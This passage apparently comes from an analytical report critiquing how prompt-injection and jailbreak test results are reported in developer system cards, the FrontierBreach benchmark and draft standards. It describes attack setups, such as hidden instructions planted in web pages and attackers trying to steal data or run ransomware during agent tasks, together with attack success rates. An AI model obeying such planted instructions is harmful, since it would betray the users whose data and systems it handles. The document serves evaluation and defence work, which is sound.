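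The card's injection tables leave out confidence intervals. They show the best score in bold, with a note that the bolding ignores the margin of error. Elsewhere, the card does report a margin: Mythos 5.1 scores 99.67% on a test of 300 harmful election prompts, with a margin of 0.66 points. Readers can calculate the missing intervals from the published counts. In the browser test, attackers succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 7 of 110 against Opus 5. The 95% Wilson intervals are 5% to 16% and 3% to 13%, which overlap so much that the test doesn't clearly separate the two models.

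The missing false alarm rate for the probes is harder to fix. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the section doesn't report how often they raised an alarm, on attacks or on harmless data. The card's summary also gives no rates for the separate classifiers that block cyber requests. It says only that Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

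The section also gives neither an error rate for its success checks nor the terms on which Gray Swan ran the outside tests. Anthropic reviewed the successful browser attacks by hand, but that can only catch failed attacks that were counted as successes, not successful attacks that the checks missed.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports its internal injection tests much more briefly. Robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and robustness to direct attacks reached 99.99%. The failure rate for indirect attacks therefore fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. The card names the attacker, GPT-Red, and the unit, an average over queries to the defending model.

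The text around those results doesn't include the number of queries or scenarios, so a reader can't calculate a confidence interval or tell whether the failures cluster in a few scenarios.

OpenAI also trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, and the text gives no separate result for an attacker that the model hadn't trained against. The jailbreak tests in the same card are more informative. Half of their fixed prompts come from an attacker that supplied no training data, the scores have 95% intervals, and a further test measures how well the model resists as the attacker gets more tries. OpenAI could do all three in its injection tests.

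Developers seem to be publishing more. An earlier comparison by VentureBeat found that only one of three developers reported how attack success grew with repeated tries, or compared results with safeguards on and off. VentureBeat also cited an outside test in which the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation, and noted that OpenAI's card had no equivalent figures. The Astra card now includes such figures for jailbreaks.

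Readers also have to start over every few months, when new system cards come out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, eleven weeks after the Astra card and about a week after Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2. If each card contained the same ten rows, a buyer could quickly see which rows had changed.

### FrontierBreach

*FrontierBreach* is a public benchmark from November 2026 by PromptArmor, an AI security company. It adds attacks to tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and bases them on attacks that PromptArmor's threat intelligence team has found in the real world. The agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while the attacker tries to steal data or run ransomware. Its long tasks and serious harms make it a useful addition to tests that use short tasks.

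The leaderboard covers 22 models, all at medium effort, and gives a 95% interval for each. Results range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. GPT-6 Astra is at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 are both at 10.0%. The intervals let readers see that the order of third and fourth place means little, because 7.6% ± 3.8 and 10.0% ± 4.2 overlap widely.

The note under the leaderboard gives "k=5" without explaining whether the rate counts single attempts or scenarios broken within five attempts. All 22 rates match a whole number of successes out of 210 (5 for Carbon, 21 for Opus 5, 192 for Grok 4.5), so the denominator is almost certainly 210. That could be 210 single attempts, five at each of 42 scenarios, or 210 scenarios, each attempted five times.

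On the first reading, one attempt in ten succeeds against Opus 5. On the second, attackers had five tries at each of 210 scenarios and broke 21, so the single-attempt rate could be as low as 21 out of 1,050, or 2%. The intervals are about as wide as the standard formula gives for 210 independent results, which is reasonable for 210 different scenarios but too narrow for 42 scenarios repeated five times.

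The leaderboard also lists models by name alone, so it doesn't show which scaffold ran them or which safeguards were on. A company that uses Opus 5 with auto mode can't tell from the 10.0% how exposed it is.

PromptArmor reports that attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. Carbon appears to have been added later, because the average is exactly 34.9% without it and 33.4% with it. Either average depends on how many weak models are in the list and doesn't show how vulnerable any one agent is.

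### What testers stand to gain

Developers have a commercial interest in low attack success rates, and security vendors in high ones. PromptArmor, for example, lists high attack success first among the four advances it claims for FrontierBreach, which it advertises as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Either side can get the number it wants without cheating, through its choice of attacks, safeguards and unit of measurement.

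Opus 5 shows how much room:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Publisher | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, auto mode on | Anthropic | 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Anthropic | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 10 attempts | Anthropic | 3.6% |
| FrontierBreach, k=5 | PromptArmor | 10.0% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, no probes | Anthropic | 90.93% of attempts |

If FrontierBreach counts scenarios broken within five attempts, the closest comparable figure is between 0.4% and 3.6%, and the vendor's rate is at least about three times the developer's. This gap is consistent with their incentives, but harder tasks and newer attacks could explain it equally well. The last row doesn't fit those incentives, since the developer reported the worst figure by far.

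The incentive is easier to see in what each publisher puts first. In the executive summary of its card, Anthropic calls the new model its most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. The stronger coding attacker's 56.87% success rate against Fable 5.1 appears only in the detailed section, eighty pages later, where a manager who reads only the summary will miss it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure, and says it will use that attacker as its main coding test from now on.

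A result is more believable when it goes against its publisher's interests. The 90.93% is one such result, and so is PromptArmor's 2.4% for Carbon, which gives customers one less reason to buy protection. A low rate from a developer or a high rate from a security vendor needs more support from the rest of the table.

Hiring an outside tester helps less than it seems to when the developer picks the tester and can keep a bad result private. The tester also wants to be hired again. Gray Swan has competing interests, because it depends on developers for access to their models but also offers automated red-teaming, which looks better when its attacks succeed. A government institute has nothing to sell, but it too usually needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release. The last row of the table lets readers allow for these interests but can't remove them.

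### Existing guidance

No official standard yet covers adversarial tests of agents. Several documents cover parts of the job.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, announced the most official of the reporting guidelines, a draft called AI 800-2. NIST released the draft in January 2026 for comments until the end of March, and compliance is voluntary. The draft covers how evaluators of language models and agents should define their objectives, choose and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. CAISI, which is part of NIST, wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also hopes to help people who buy AI systems based on such reports.

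The NIST guidelines cover automated benchmarks, such as a fixed set of injection scenarios. They don't cover public competitions, and a test in which the attacker learns from each failure is at best a borderline case. NIST says CAISI expects to write further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves a similar gap. It excludes both red-team testing and tests of agents, so an adversarial test of an agent is out of scope on both counts. It notes that many of its practices still apply to tests of agents, but refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the extra problems that agents raise, such as the design of the scaffold and the sandbox. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which is where readers of an attack success rate most need help.

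The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, is an academic proposal with no official standing. It covers whether an agent needs the tested ability to pass a task, whether the success check recognises a real success, and whether the benchmark's publishers report its known flaws. Zhu's team found that one popular benchmark counted empty answers as successes. The checklist is designed for tests of ability, in which an agent that does nothing should score zero. In an attack test, the same agent would get a perfect prevention rate, so a tester who uses the checklist has to add a minimum score on ordinary tasks. The checklist also has no items on the attacker's knowledge, the number of tries the attacker gets, or alarms.

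*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the document closest to the subject, but it has the weakest standing. It is an Internet-Draft proposing a benchmark to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. All four named authors work at China Mobile. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and according to its front page, this one should be cited only as work in progress. It expires on January 6, 2027 unless someone renews it.

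The draft defines the system under test to include the model, memory, tools, sandbox and permissions, and it accepts only inputs that testers can control and reproduce. Its 55 metrics include resistance to indirect injection and whether the operator keeps logs for at least six months. Each metric is the share of test cases passed, and a case counts as failed if the agent doesn't respond in time.

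That last rule mixes security with reliability. Out of 100 injection cases, one agent might obey the attacker in 4 and time out in 16, while another obeys in 20 and never times out. Both would score 80%, although the second obeys the attacker five times as often. A metric for actions that depart from the user's intent has a related problem. The agent can satisfy it by either alerting somebody or blocking the action, so the score doesn't separate detection from prevention. None of the 55 metrics measures the false alarm rate.

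The formula also doesn't include how many tries the attacker gets. For indirect injection, Han and colleagues tell the tester to build web pages with hidden instructions and have the agent read them, but they don't say how many pages to build or whether to revise the ones that fail. Two laboratories could follow the draft and publish pass rates of 100% and 10% for the same agent because the first used ten old attacks and the second used a trained attacker.

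### Should testers publish their attacks?

Readers can check a test far better if they can see the attacks. They can judge whether an outsider could have written the planted text, run the attacks on their own systems, and look for duplicates. Because one benchmark's prompts were public, Chouldechova and colleagues could read them and found that most of the political ones didn't clearly break the policy.

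But anyone who can paste a paragraph into an email can use a working injection, whereas criminals usually need some skill to turn a description of a software flaw into an attack. Developers also can't patch a model as quickly as ordinary software, and old models stay in service. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so an attack that worked only on Opus 4.8, the older model, would still have reached people who thought they were using Fable 5.1.

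Published attacks also end up in training data. Fable 5.1's data runs to June 2026, less than three months before its release, so it could include attacks that researchers published that spring. A model trained on the attacks will score better on them, but perhaps no better on new ones. Putting the attacks behind a login helps a little, because Anthropic says its crawler doesn't access pages that require one, but people can still copy the attacks to a public page.

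One of several compromises testers have tried is to delay publication until developers have had time to respond. This protects users but makes the results harder to verify, because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the system by the time anyone can rerun the attacks. Outsiders can then confirm that the attacks look sensible and that the tester counted them correctly, but they will probably never be able to confirm the rate itself.

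Another option is to keep the test set private permanently. Anthropic never uses its 110 browser environments in training, and NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on data they haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme aims to assess models more rigorously and objectively than public benchmarks allow. It begins with models that process images and text, and doesn't cover agents yet. A private set held by a neutral body lets buyers compare rival systems fairly, but outsiders can't spot a badly written scenario or a broken success check. Running the tests on a hosted model even once also sends every prompt to its provider, and the tester has to trust the provider not to keep the prompts or train on them.

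Testers can also share attacks with government institutes. Gray Swan, for example, built its injection benchmark with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. The institutes can judge the evidence and have no product to defend. Other readers, who don't see the evidence, have to rely on the institute's assessment, which helps them only if the institute publishes it.

The remaining option is to publish only attacks that no longer work. Readers learn what the attacks looked like, but they can't reproduce the published rate because the attacks used to measure it are still withheld. A sample of outdated attacks may also make the test look cruder than it was. It is also hard to be sure that an attack has stopped working everywhere. Some browser attacks that Anthropic developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeed against newer models when the safeguards are off.

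For the alignment section of its September card, which is separate from the injection tests, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it whether a near-final draft left out or misrepresented anything important. The prompt listed what the company wanted to withhold, including competitively sensitive information and details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model. The model can read far more than an outside auditor could. But it is no substitute for one, because Anthropic trained it, chose what it could see and told it which omissions to accept.

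An outside auditor doesn't need to see everything, in any case. Suppose the developer of the email assistant keeps all its attacks private but lets an auditor pick 30 of the 300 scenarios at random and read their full logs, attack text included. If the developer had scored 10% of the scenarios wrongly, the auditor would find at least one mistake with probability of about

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 1% of scenarios contain mistakes, the auditor's chance of finding one falls to about 26%. An error of that size matters when the claim is that the failure rate is below 2%, and the auditor would have to read most of the logs to be confident of finding it.
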